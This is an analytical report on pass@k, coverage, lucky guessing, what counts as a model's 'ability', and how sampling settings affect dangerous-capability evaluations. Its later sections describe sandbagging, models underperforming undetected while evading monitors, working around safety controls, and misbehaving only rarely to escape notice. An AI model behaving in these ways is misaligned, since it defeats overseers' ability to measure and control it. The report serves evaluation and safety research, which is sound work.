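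Power sampling helped the models that Zhang and colleagues tested much less. On MATH-500, it raised Qwen3-4B-Base from 71.1 to 73.5 percent, while reinforcement learning reached 84.4 percent. The gain from power sampling was smaller partly because their ordinary sampling used T = 0.6, so the baseline already included the easy gain from a lower temperature. On the 60 AIME problems from 2024 and 2025, power sampling averaged 11.7 percent, compared with 15.0 percent for greedy decoding and 23.0 percent for the model trained with reinforcement learning. It also nearly doubled the share of AIME outputs that never reached a final answer, from 12 to 22 percent. Favouring probable outputs helps only when they tend to be right, which is less often true on hard tasks.

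Zhang and colleagues then combined the two models. At each token, they used the trained model's top choice if it differed from the base model's, and otherwise sampled from the base model at T = 0.6. Only about 4 percent of tokens came from the trained model, but pass@1 on the 120 AIME problems rose from 10.0 to 18.4 percent, close to the trained model's 19.3. With 256 attempts per problem, the combination solved 67.5 percent, compared with 61.4 percent for the trained model alone.

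In this case, most of the gain in accuracy came from a small number of choices, and the model could make them without losing as much variety elsewhere. The method takes too much computation for everyday use because both models have to run at every token, and someone must still train the second model first.

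## What a rare correct output shows about a model's ability

People disagree about whether a model that solves a task once in 1,000 attempts has the ability to solve it. The dispute over what reinforcement learning adds to a base model depends largely on this question, as the earlier one over GPT-3 did. The argument from a rare success to an ability has three premises:

1. The output is correct.
2. It did not arise by chance.
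3. The model did the work, rather than the sampler or the person who selected the output.

The conclusion is that the model has the ability. Any of the premises can fail, and the conclusion also depends on what "ability" means.

If a program checks only the final answer, an output marked correct may still rest on invalid reasoning. Song and Zheng (2026) warn in *Rethinking LLM Pruning via Test-Time Scaling* that a grader's acceptance does not establish that a derivation is valid. In Yue and Qu's geometry study, GPT-5.4 accepted only 12 of 195 derivations that ended in the right number.

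### When chance can produce the answer

The answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a blind guess has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right. The chance that at least one of 1,024 blind guesses is right is 1 − 0.999<sup>1024</sup>, or 64 percent. Blind guessing would therefore solve about 19 of a year's 30 problems at least once. Qwen3-4B solved 18 of the AIME 2025 problems with 1,024 attempts at each, at T = 0.6. The model is better than the guesser because it solves the easy problems repeatedly, but coverage alone doesn't show this, since it counts a problem as solved after one correct answer.

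The number of correct outputs on one problem gives some evidence of whether they were luck. In 1,024 blind guesses, two or more are right 27 percent of the time, and five or more only 0.4 percent of the time. Based on the count alone, Qwen3-4B's two correct outputs on the sine problem could therefore be lucky guesses. Their sound reasoning is better evidence that they were not.

Models make informed guesses, so they can sometimes produce a correct answer without solving the problem. For example, if a model narrows the answer to 50 plausible numbers, including the correct one, and picks among them evenly, it will be right about 20 times in 1,024 attempts.

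Wu and colleagues checked the reasoning on every AIME problem where a model was right in at most 32 of 1,024 outputs. They gave GPT-5 each correct output along with several human-written solutions, and asked it to reject any output with a flaw so serious that the right answer could be a coincidence. When they raised the number of samples from 1,024 to 13,312, Qwen3-4B seemed to solve more problems, but GPT-5 rejected the reasoning behind all the new successes.

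Without this check, coverage would have appeared to keep growing. But the check usually doesn't apply when a model guesses among fewer than about 32 plausible answers, because the model is right too often. GPT-5 can also reject sound reasoning by mistake, which would make the plateau look flatter than it is.

Chance is a much weaker explanation for a correct long program or proof than for a correct short answer. If a program needs 100 correct tokens, random guessing between only two candidates for each would get them all right about once in 10<sup>30</sup> attempts. A single long program that passes thorough tests is therefore strong evidence that the model's probabilities favour correct code. However, the model may have memorized the program from its training data, in which case its success is weak evidence of how well it would do on a new task.

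### Estimating how many correct answers are guesses

On multiple-choice tests, Althoubi estimates the share of lucky answers by assuming that a model either knows the answer or guesses evenly among the options. If *a* is the model's accuracy, *c* the accuracy of blind guessing and *K* the share of questions it knows, then *a* = *K* + (1 − *K*)*c*, which gives

$$K = \frac{a-c}{1-c}$$

Gemma-3-12B scored 38.6 percent on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions with four options each. Blind guessing would score 25 percent, so *K*, the share of questions the model answers correctly without guessing, is about 18 percent. Lucky guesses account for the other 20 or so points, or 53 percent of the model's correct answers.

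The same assumption limits how well a confidence signal can separate right answers from wrong ones. Althoubi measures this by the probability that the signal ranks a correct answer above a wrong one. A perfect signal would always rank a known answer higher, but it could not tell a lucky guess from an unlucky one, so it would be right only half the time on those. The highest possible value is

$$\frac{K}{a} + \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{(1-K)\,c}{a}$$

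Agreement between Gemma-3-12B's samples reached 0.605 out of a possible 0.735, so it looks less poor than it would against a perfect score of 1.

The 53 percent is a rough estimate, because guesses can be right more or less often than chance. A model that can always rule out two of the four options but can't choose between the others will score about 50 percent, and the formula will count a third of the answers as known. If plausible wrong options make a model's guesses right less often than chance, the formula will underestimate how many of its correct answers come from knowledge.

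A model can also look reliable by luck. Two wrong answers from Gemma-3-12B to the same GPQA question agreed 62 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected if it guessed afresh among the three wrong options, so it seems to return to the same option when it is wrong. A model that always picks the same option on a question it can't answer will be right every time on about a quarter of such questions, and more samples won't show that it was lucky. Changing the order of the options might show this. Althoubi cites an experiment by Kaihua Ding in which shuffling the options lowered the accuracy of the majority answer from 50 to 29 percent.

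### What the sampler and the selector contribute

The model's probabilities determine how often a correct output appears. The sampler uses random numbers to select the output on each attempt, and these numbers contain no information about the task, so credit for a correct proof seems to belong to the model rather than the sampler.

Selection adds information. A verifier that finds the one correct output among 1,000 has ruled out 999 wrong ones, which the model could not do by itself. Comparing the model's success rate with that of blind guessing gives a rough estimate of how much the model and selection each contribute. On the sine problem, Qwen3-4B was right twice in 1,024 attempts, about double the blind rate, so if the reasoning is ignored, selection accounts for nearly all of the improvement over guessing. If a model writes the 100-token program correctly once in 1,000 attempts, the model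 has improved the odds by a factor of about 10<sup>27</sup>, and selection improves them by a further factor of 1,000.

The person who writes the prompt may also do part of the task. In *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models*, Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4-Turbo to rephrase mathematics problems while keeping their meaning. One problem is to find how much to invest at 7 percent a year, compounded quarterly, to have $60,000 after five years. A rephrased version gives the growth as 1.75 percent a quarter for 20 quarters. The model no longer has to divide 7 by 4 or multiply 5 by 4, so a correct answer is partly due to the rephrasing.

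A person who keeps rewording a prompt until the right answer appears can give away part of the answer without noticing. The failed wordings should also count as attempts. If someone finds a prompt after 100 tries and then gets ten correct outputs out of ten with it, that result does not show that the model succeeds whenever a user asks.

### Counting only tasks that a model solves often enough

If a model's chance *p* of solving a task in one attempt is above zero, pass@k for that task approaches 1 as *k* grows. A model with a one-in-a-million success rate on a task has a 95 percent chance of solving it within three million attempts. At any temperature above zero, the softmax gives every token some probability. Unless the sampling method cuts off unlikely tokens, the model can therefore produce any text that fits within the output limit, including a correct solution to every task that has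 one. With unlimited attempts, even a model that produces near-random text would reach full coverage.

Random guessing would eventually solve any task, but for long programs nobody could make enough attempts. Tasks with few possible answers need far fewer. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on newly generated probability problems whose answers took only 30 different values. The model solved every problem at least once in 8,192 attempts, but guessing randomly among the 30 values would solve 97 percent of them within 100 attempts.

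Le and colleagues recommend keeping *k*, the number of samples, between 2 and 32, because flawed reasoning is more likely to reach the right answer by chance when there are more samples. But the safe range depends on the number of possible answers. With 30 possible answers, 32 blind guesses include the right one 66 percent of the time. On GPQA-Diamond, they report pass@32 scores between about 50 and 85 percent. If they used its usual four-option format, blind guessing would have scored 99.99 percent, higher than every model they tested.

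Dragoi and colleagues propose a different measure, Cover@τ, which is the share of tasks with a one-attempt success rate of at least *τ*:

$$\text{Cover@}\tau = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\{p_i \ge \tau\}$$

Here *N* is the number of tasks, and the bold 1 is one if a task meets the threshold and zero otherwise. A low threshold measures breadth, or how many tasks the model solves at least sometimes, while a high threshold measures depth, or how many it solves dependably. The three HumanEval tasks discussed earlier had success rates of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. Their pass@100 is 80 percent, their Cover@0.1 is 67 percent and their Cover@0.8 is 33 percent.

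The two measures are closely related:

$$\text{pass@}k = \int_0^1 k(1-\tau)^{k-1}\,\text{Cover@}\tau \; d\tau$$

Pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ over all thresholds τ, because a task with success rate *p* counts towards Cover@τ for every threshold up to *p*, and integrating the weight from 0 to *p* gives 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>, the task's pass@k. At *k* = 1, all thresholds have equal weight. At *k* = 100, half the weight is on thresholds below 0.7 percent, so pass@100 barely measures how dependably a model solves a task.

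Dragoi and colleagues compared the original Qwen model with versions trained further with reinforcement learning, one using ordinary GRPO and another using KL-Cov, which is meant to stop outputs from becoming too uniform. The table gives percentages for an integration task and for the average of five mathematics tasks from the OMEGA collection. In both cases, the test problems differed in kind from the training problems.

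| Model | Integration, pass@1 | Integration, Cover@0.2 | Integration, Cover@0.8 | OMEGA, pass@1 | OMEGA, Cover@0.2 | OMEGA, Cover@0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 49.7 | 55.7 | 39.7 | 8.3 | 14.9 | 1.1 |
| GRPO | 59.7 | 66.0 | 48.7 | 17.9 | 22.7 | 12.0 |
| KL-Cov | 58.6 | 62.0 | 56.3 | 28.3 | 33.6 | 23.3 |

On the integration task, GRPO and KL-Cov had almost the same pass@1, but there were more problems that GRPO solved at least a fifth of the time, and more that KL-Cov solved at least four fifths of the time. On the harder version of the probability problems, the original model did better than the trained ones when each was given many attempts. It also did well on Cover@τ at thresholds below 1 percent, but its score dropped sharply at 2.5 percent.

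A success-rate threshold excludes guessing only if it is higher than the rate at which guesses succeed. Blind guessing among 30 answers succeeds 3.3 percent of the time, so it would pass a threshold of 2.5 percent. Dragoi and colleagues acknowledge that Cover@τ checks only final answers, so it can count a correct answer reached by flawed reasoning as a success.

Any particular threshold is also somewhat arbitrary. Wang and colleagues chose 12.5 percent because eight attempts at a task then produce one correct output on average, and they describe such tasks as reliably solvable. Few users would call a task reliably solvable at exactly that rate, because a single attempt fails seven times out of eight and all eight attempts fail 34 percent of the time.

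### What search and training can build on

A defender of large-*k* coverage can reply that it is meant to measure the share of problems for which a search or training method has at least one correct output to work with, not the model's reliability. Someone with a proof checker can use a model that proves a theorem once in 1,000 attempts, since the checker will find the correct proof.

Reinforcement learning also needs some successes to learn from. If a model solves a task 1 percent of the time, sampling 32 outputs instead of eight raises the chance of at least one success from 8 to 28 percent, but sampling more outputs doesn't help if the model's success rate is zero.

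For each training problem, Le and colleagues combined eight outputs for the original wording with eight for each of three rephrasings. When measured before training, this made groups where every output received the same reward 18.6 percent less common for Qwen3-1.7B-Base and 13.8 percent less common for Qwen3-4B-Base. Some of this reduction must come from having 32 outputs instead of eight. But models trained this way had a higher pass@32 than models trained on 32 outputs for the original wording, so the rephrasing helped too.

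The reply is convincing when the correct answers come from sound reasoning. A lucky guess raises coverage as much as a real solution does, but rewarding it in training reinforces any flawed reasoning that came before it.

Coverage also doesn't show how many attempts a model needs to find a success. Song and Zheng measured this for pruned models, which have had parts removed to save memory. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B contains many sub-networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. On AIME 2026, the full model needed 20 attempts per problem to reach 90 percent of its eventual coverage. With half the experts removed, it needed 22, and with 80 percent removed, it needed 1,319 and generated about 60 times as many tokens. Yet with 2,048 attempts per problem, the full model solved 29 of the 30 problems and the most heavily pruned one solved 27.

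### What zero successes prove

If a model fails on all of *n* independent attempts, its success rate *p* is probably low but not necessarily zero. The usual 95 percent upper limit on *p* is the rate at which *n* failures in a row would happen only 5 percent of the time. Solving (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 1,000 failed attempts, the limit is about 0.3 percent.

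A success rate just under the 0.3 percent limit is still useful to someone who can make 10,000 attempts, since it would produce almost 30 correct outputs on average. When an evaluator applies the limit to many tasks, it will be wrong for some of them. Of 100 tasks with a true success rate of 0.3 percent, about five will show no success in 1,000 attempts.

Wang and colleagues apply the rule to 128 failed attempts, which gives an upper limit of 2.3 percent on the success rate, and treat success on such tasks as effectively impossible. This conclusion is too strong, because a task with a 1 percent success rate would still have a 63 percent chance of being solved at least once in the next 100 attempts.

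A single correct output also gives only an imprecise estimate of a model's success rate. One correct output in 1,000 is compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a rate anywhere from about 1 in 40,000 to 1 in 180. It does show that the rate is above zero, while no number of failures could show that the rate is exactly zero.

The upper bound on the success rate inferred from zero successes applies only to the prompt and settings that the evaluator used. A thousand attempts with greedy decoding are little more than one attempt repeated, so they don't support that bound. Song and Zheng say their results depend on the prompt, the sampling method, the output limit and the grader, and that unseen successes "may be rare rather than impossible". When they doubled the output limit to about 16,000 tokens, a model with 30 percent of its layers removed solved five AIME problems instead of three, with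 the same number of attempts.

The full Qwen3.6 model failed 2,048 times in a row on each of 46 of the 272 Minerva problems. A version with 80 percent of its experts removed solved 23 of those 46. Removing experts is unlikely to have taught the model any mathematics, so the full model may well have had a small chance of solving some of those 23. Guessing and differences in grading could explain others.

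### Three meanings of "can do"

Much of the disagreement comes from using "can do" in three senses. It can mean that a model does a task reliably, that it does the task sometimes, or that someone could get it to do the task, and each of these claims needs different evidence.

| Meaning | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| Does so reliably | A high success rate over repeated attempts and varied versions of the task | Frequent failures |
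| Does so sometimes | One sound output that guessing would almost never produce | No success in *n* attempts, which limits the rate to about 3/*n* |
| Could be brought to do so | Success after a better prompt, supplied intermediate results or limited training | Failure after serious efforts of this kind |

*Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines capability as a stable pattern of performance over groups of similar tasks, so a single output, right or wrong, cannot establish whether a model has it. A wrong output may come from an unlucky sample, ambiguous wording or a mistake in reading the answer.

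Philosophers who study human abilities also worry about luck. In *Ability's Two Dimensions of Robustness*, Kikkert imagines a novice who happens to solve a Rubik's cube while blindfolded, with no control over the result. Kikkert distinguishes this control from a second feature of ability, being able to perform the act in a variety of circumstances. For a language model, repeating the same prompt tests something like control, and changing the wording or details of the task tests something like the ability to succeed in varied circumstances.

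The weaker sense also has a place in philosophy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) describes Alfred Mele's distinction between simple and intentional ability. Someone who rolls a six with a fair die was able to roll a six in the simple sense, but had no control over the outcome. (The article reserves "ability" for agents and would describe a mere object as having dispositions, which leaves open whether a language model has abilities at all.)

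A model that only rarely produces a sound proof is unreliable, but luck doesn't explain how it got many interdependent steps right. The philosopher Turri has argued that achievements can come from unreliable abilities. *Reliable Knowledge*, a reply to him, objects that many achievements, such as winning a darts tournament, require reliable abilities. Both points apply to models, since one correct proof is enough to settle a theorem, but an agent that handles bookings has to succeed every day.

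Other accounts of ability also include what a model could do with help. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026) studies models that handle images as well as text, and breaks a task into steps that depend on earlier ones. It defines natural capability as the success rate without help, and intrinsic capability as the success rate when the model receives the correct results of the earlier steps. It also tests how far wrong earlier results mislead the model. A model that fails to calculate an area because it misread a chart may have low natural capability but high intrinsic capability at the calculation.

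In Wang and colleagues' five-step example, a model that almost never completes the whole task would complete the last step 30 percent of the time if given the results of the first four. The low overall rate therefore doesn't mean that there is a step the model can't do. Wang and colleagues define a model that never succeeds despite exhaustive sampling as lacking the capability, but they also say that zero successes can hide its underlying potential.

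*What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024) offers a definition that falls between these views. Roughly, a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". If a better prompt only gets the model to attempt the task, and it then succeeds reliably, it already had the capability. A model that tries every time and succeeds once in 1,000 attempts does not have the capability under this definition.

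If a model's ability includes what it could do with help, that help needs a limit, because enough training could teach a model almost anything. The Stanford article's distinction between general and specific ability helps set one. A trained tennis player without a racquet still has the general ability to serve and lacks only the means. Someone who has never played cannot serve yet, though they might learn with a year of lessons. A model that fails under greedy decoding but usually succeeds at T = 0.7 is like the trained player, because it needs only a change of setting. A model that needs thousands of worked solutions to the same kind of task is more like the beginner. Training on single steps, as in Wang and colleagues' experiment, falls somewhere in between.

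## Sampling settings in capability evaluations

AI developers and some governments test models before release for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer systems. They want an upper bound on what each model can do, because a developer who underestimates a model may release it without the safeguards it needs.

One attempt per task at temperature 0 can fall far short of that bound, because it misses every task where the model's most probable answer is wrong. If the model has a 20 percent chance of answering each of those tasks correctly at temperature 0.7, ten attempts per task will solve about 90 percent of them.

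### Two kinds of upper bound

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* defines a capability evaluation as a procedure that puts an upper limit on a model's score on a measure of risk in a particular deployment. The measure might be the number of hidden weaknesses the model inserts into a company's code each month. Evaluators build a similar task, elicit the best performance they can, and use the result to estimate the limit for the real deployment.

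Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, separates two purposes of elicitation. One, human-bounding elicitation, estimates what people could get out of a model. A team of testers takes the place of the attackers, and the bound holds if the team is at least as capable. A team of 100 full-time contractors probably has more people and more skill than the lone terrorists it stands in for, but not more than the whole community of open-source developers. The testers should therefore make at least as many attempts as a real attacker could make, at any sampling setting the attacker could choose.

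Generalization-bounding elicitation estimates what a model might do by itself when something in deployment triggers behaviour that did not appear in testing. No user picks the best of many outputs, and the first harmful action counts, so the most relevant measurement is how often harmful actions occur across many varied inputs at the deployed model's sampling settings.

More attempts do not help if a model deliberately underperforms, or "sandbags", every time. Redwood Research suggests training the model further on the dangerous task, since rewarding success should remove the underperformance. But a model might sandbag only on the few tasks that matter most. If evaluators train it on five of ten dangerous tasks and test it on the other five, the training may not include the one task on which it sandbags.

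Evidence on current models comes from system cards, which are developers' published reports on their model tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model could underperform without being detected when testers pushed it to evade OpenAI's monitors. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that a check of 800 transcripts from dangerous-capability tests found no sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) that would have changed the results.

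### Choosing the number of attempts

Pass@k is the right measure for someone who can check results, with *k* set to the number of attempts they can afford. At $2 per attempt, $1,000 buys 500 attempts. If each has a 0.5 percent chance of success, at least one succeeds 92 percent of the time. An evaluator who makes only 50 attempts has a 22 percent chance of seeing a success, and one who makes a single attempt will almost certainly record a failure.

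For an agent that can delete a customer's database, the right measures are the one-attempt failure rate and pass^k, because a later success does not restore the data.

Many dangerous projects have several steps, so success depends heavily on whether the user can recognize a wrong answer. Suppose a model gets each of ten steps right 80 percent of the time. A user who cannot check the answers completes all ten steps 11 percent of the time, while a user who can test each answer and ask up to three times per step does so 92 percent of the time. OpenAI makes a related argument about biological weapons: it is less concerned about one harmful response getting past one layer of defence, because it expects an attacker to need repeated, tailored help over many steps.

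In tests of a model's defences, the attacker, rather than the model, needs only one success. In one of OpenAI's tests, automated attackers make *n* attempts to obtain harmful help, and the model passes only if all *n* fail. A model with a 99.9 percent chance of resisting each independent attempt would have only a 37 percent chance of resisting all of 1,000 attempts.

### What evaluators report

*A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes how a government evaluator elicits a model's capabilities. Its techniques include better prompts, tools such as a Python interpreter, and sampling several responses and choosing the best. The institute cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as using five to twenty times as much training compute. It also considers how much computing power different attackers have and how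 well they can judge a model's outputs. The post doesn't prescribe a temperature or number of attempts, which makes sense if both should depend on the attacker.

Developers' system cards give more detail about the number of attempts than about temperature. Anthropic's standard setup averages five trials at maximum reasoning effort and "default sampling settings", but Anthropic's description doesn't give their values. OpenAI's descriptions of its main cybersecurity benchmarks also omit the temperature. The table shows how the two companies count successes and includes results from Irregular, an outside security company that tested GPT-6 Astra.

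| Test | Reported by | Attempts per task | How successes count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox exploits | Anthropic | 5 | Share of all attempts that succeed |
| ExploitBench | Anthropic | 5 in each of two modes | Average progress per attempt, and number of complete successes |
| ExploitBench | OpenAI | 5 | One complete success earns full credit |
| SRE-Bench (analysing compiled software) | OpenAI | 1 and 4 | Pass@1 and pass@4 |
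| CyScenarioBench (long attacks) | OpenAI, from Irregular | Not stated | Share of tasks solved at least once, and average success rate |

ExploitBench scores depend heavily on how successes are counted. The benchmark tests whether agents can exploit 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. Claude Mythos 5.1 succeeded completely in 222 of 410 attempts, or 54 percent. GPT-6 Astra scored 100 percent under a rule that gives full credit for one success in five attempts. Mythos 5.1 would score 98 percent under that rule if it had a 54 percent chance on every flaw. Its real score would probably be lower because some flaws are harder than others, but the two published figures use different rules, so they can't be used to tell which model is better. OpenAI also warns that its result may be too high because GPT-6 Astra had seen old vulnerabilities in training. In one case, the model failed to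 exploit the flaw it was given and used another that it recalled.

The scoring rule can also change the apparent gap between two models. On CyScenarioBench, GPT-6 Astra solved nine of ten tasks at least once, and its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol solved six. The gap in average success rate was wider, with Astra at 59 percent and Sol at 27 percent.

An attacker can choose the target as well as repeat the attempt. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 on roughly 830 entry points into open-source software, and the model earned the top score, which required taking control of a program, on 17 of them, or about 2 percent. An attacker who does not care which program to break into needs only one of those 17.

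Machine-learning research is one of the four main risk areas covered in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). DeepMind had earlier reported a score of about 0.15 in this area for a model that made one attempt per task. When it recalculated the score with several attempts, the figure rose to about 0.72.

In 2025, outside critics cited that change when they objected that OpenAI and Anthropic still allowed only one attempt on AI research tasks. Real users can often try several times and keep the best result. Anthropic had once planned to count a task as passed if the model solved it once in ten tries, reasoning that a developer could probably improve such a model easily. That reasoning seems right for a test meant to find an upper bound.

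The critics also complained, more broadly, that companies seldom explain which result would have changed their conclusion. Choosing a better *k* does not fix this, because a pass@10 of 60 percent means little without a threshold. Formal scores also matter less than they did. Anthropic judges that Mythos 5.1 cannot dramatically speed up AI research mainly on the basis of its staff's daily experience with the model, and that experience has no *k* or temperature to report.

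### Rare behaviour at scale

A behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 requests will occur about 100 times in 10 million. A test with 1,000 requests would miss it 99 percent of the time, and evaluators would need about 300,000 requests for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once.

Anthropic's internal monitoring detected Mythos 5.1 working around safety controls in fewer than 0.01 percent of monitored outputs. Even if the rate were exactly 0.01 percent, a test of 1,000 outputs would have about a 90 percent chance of containing no examples.

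A behaviour can occur at the same average rate in different ways, which call for different tests. Suppose evaluators write 100 requests and draw 1,000 outputs for each. If every request has a 1 in 100,000 chance of triggering the behaviour each time an output is drawn, the evaluators have a 63 percent chance of seeing it. If instead one request in 100,000 triggers it every time and the rest never do, they have only a 0.1 percent chance, because their 100 requests almost certainly don't include one that triggers it. In the second case, drawing more outputs from the same requests would not help.

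*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to estimate such risks from far fewer requests. The method measures each request's elicitation probability, the chance that one output shows the behaviour. This is the one-attempt success rate, except that "success" is now something the developer wants to avoid. A request that has never produced a harmful output may still have a one-in-a-million chance of producing one, and how these small probabilities vary between requests gives information about the riskiest requests.

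Let *Q*(*n*) be the elicitation probability that one request in *n* reaches or exceeds. Using a standard result about extreme values, Jones and colleagues assume that for large *n*

$$-\ln Q(n) = C\,n^{-\beta}$$

They fit the constants *C* and *β* to the ten highest probabilities in the test and extend the curve to larger *n*.

Suppose the worst request in 100 has a 10<sup>−6</sup> probability of producing harmful output, and the worst in 1,000 has a probability of 10<sup>−4</sup>. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, and the formula predicts that it will shrink by another third each time the number of requests grows tenfold. The worst request in 10,000 should have a probability of about 0.2 percent, and the worst in 100,000 about 1.7 percent. A test with 1,000 requests would probably have produced no harmful output, yet extrapolating from its results predicts that a large deployment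 will include requests that produce it fairly often.

To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 requests for harmful information about each of 19 chemical and biological substances, sampling at T = 1. They used small sets of requests to forecast the highest probability in sets of up to 90,000. When they forecast from 900 requests to 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

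Across all the sizes tested, 72 percent of forecasts were that close, and the average error was 1.7 powers of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28 percent must have missed by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average. The method underestimated the risk 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the requests instead of the worst ten.

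The forecasts depend on which ten requests happen to be the worst in the test, and they rely on real users' requests resembling the test ones. In most of the experiments, the researchers also calculated the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes much less computation than drawing outputs but misses other ways to convey the same information. A forecast applies only to the sampling settings it was made for, because a higher temperature would change every probability and a cut-off for unlikely tokens could make some rare outputs impossible.

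A model could exploit the difference in scale to escape notice by deliberately misbehaving very rarely. Anthropic tested whether models could do this by telling them to take a harmless action 1 percent of the time and drawing 4,000 outputs per setting, so a model that followed the instruction would take the action about 40 times. When the prompt supplied a source of randomness or a procedure for making one, Mythos 5.1 took the action sometimes, but less than 1 percent of the time. In three settings where it had to find its own method, it never took the action. Random sampling of tokens evidently does not by itself let a model act at a requested rate.

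### Temperature compared with other means

Temperature is a fairly minor part of elicitation. *The Elicitation Game* (2025) tested models trained to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password. Better prompting recovered the ability on multiple-choice questions, but altering the models' internal signals as they ran did not. On a programming task, when the ability had been hidden with a new, more resistant method, only further training revealed it. The study recommends further training wherever evaluators can do it.

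Sampling is a poor substitute for that training. If correct programs are extremely improbable without the password, raising the temperature is unlikely to produce them, and evaluators might need millions of attempts to get one.

Mistakes in setting up a test can also matter more than temperature. When outside researchers reran some of Meta's cybersecurity tests with better elicitation, the score on one set rose from 5 to 100 percent. In a test of whether agents could complete a forbidden side task unnoticed, Anthropic found that its models succeeded in large part because their prompts had been automatically improved. By comparison, changing the temperature between 0 and 1 often barely affects average accuracy, although it can affect coverage much more.

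### Providers remove the temperature control

During 2025 and 2026, the largest AI companies stopped letting users choose the temperature on many models. In *GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user posted an error message showing that GPT-5 had rejected a temperature of 0.2 and supports only the default value of 1. Another user reported the same restriction on OpenAI's earlier reasoning models, o1, o3 and o4.

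Some of Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models already rejected other values. The *Claude Platform release notes* warn that Claude Haiku 5.5, launched in October 2026, can also return an error when given them. In August, Anthropic removed temperature, top-p and top-k from the main functions of its Python library. It scheduled Claude Sonnet 4.5 for retirement on November 30, so researchers who compared that model at T = 0 and T = 1 may soon be unable to repeat the comparison.

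Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Gemini 3.6 Flash both ignore a requested temperature, and Google says future Gemini models will return an error instead. Google advises developers who want more predictable outputs to write explicit rules into the instructions. These rules can change the model's probabilities but not how the system samples from them. Google Cloud publishes the default settings for Gemini 3.6 Flash, which are a temperature of 1.0, a top-p of 0.95 and a top-k of 64.

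Ignoring a sampling setting is worse for research than returning an error, because the evaluator may not notice. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many companies' models, ignores temperature for Claude Opus 4.7, whereas Anthropic's own interface would return an error. An evaluator who requested five temperatures through OpenRouter would get five samples from the same setting and might conclude that temperature has no effect. Evaluators can avoid this mistake by checking the provider's documentation first.

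If people can reach a model only through an interface that fixes the temperature, evaluating it at that temperature is not necessarily less realistic, because attackers cannot change the setting either. The restriction matters more if someone might steal the model's weights or if the developer plans to publish them. Anyone with the weights can choose any temperature and train the model further, so an upper bound measured at the default may no longer hold.

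Outside evaluators can still vary the number of attempts, the prompt, the tools and time allowed, and often the reasoning effort. Repeated attempts at a default temperature of 1 may capture most of the available coverage, since 1 was close to the best temperature for many attempts in several of Orly and colleagues' tests.

Reasoning effort is now the main control on some models, but the highest level is not always the best. Anthropic's *Best practices for using Claude Opus 4.7 with Claude Code* recommends maximum effort for finding a model's ceiling but warns that it can cause overthinking. On FrontierCode, a test of changes to real software, Claude Fable 5.1 scored highest at medium effort. At higher levels, it solved more of the tasks but also made more unrequested changes, which the test counts as failures. An evaluator looking for an upper bound should therefore try several effort levels,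 as one would have done with temperature.

Only a model's developer, or people using an open-weight model, can compare temperatures and cut-offs directly or check whether further training reveals more ability. Developers can also give selected testers special access. For example, OpenAI let SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, test a version of GPT-6 Astra without its usual refusals. OpenAI could give testers control over sampling in the same way.

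### What a report should state

Readers need certain details about sampling to interpret a score, in addition to the prompt, tools and reasoning effort:

- The temperature should appear as a number. "Default" is not enough, because defaults differ between models and a company can change them.
- The report should give any top-k, top-p or min-p cut-off.
- It should give the number of samples per task, which determines how much a reader can conclude from zero successes.
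- It should state *k* and the rule for a pass: whether one success is enough, whether every attempt must succeed, or whether the score is an average.
- It should list the success rate on each task. Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 52.6 percent on Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of 70 scientific computing tasks. From that average alone, its pass@4 could be anywhere from 53 percent, if it always solves some tasks and never solves the rest, to 95 percent, if all the tasks are equally hard. Anthropic does add that models solve two thirds of the tasks either at least 80 percent or at most 20 percent of the time, which points to a figure well below 95.
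- It should explain how the evaluator checked the outputs and how often the check was wrong. On DeepSWE, another programming test, Anthropic found that hidden tests had rejected some valid solutions. On ExploitGym, where a model must judge whether an exploit used the intended flaw, Anthropic had each model judge its own exploits.
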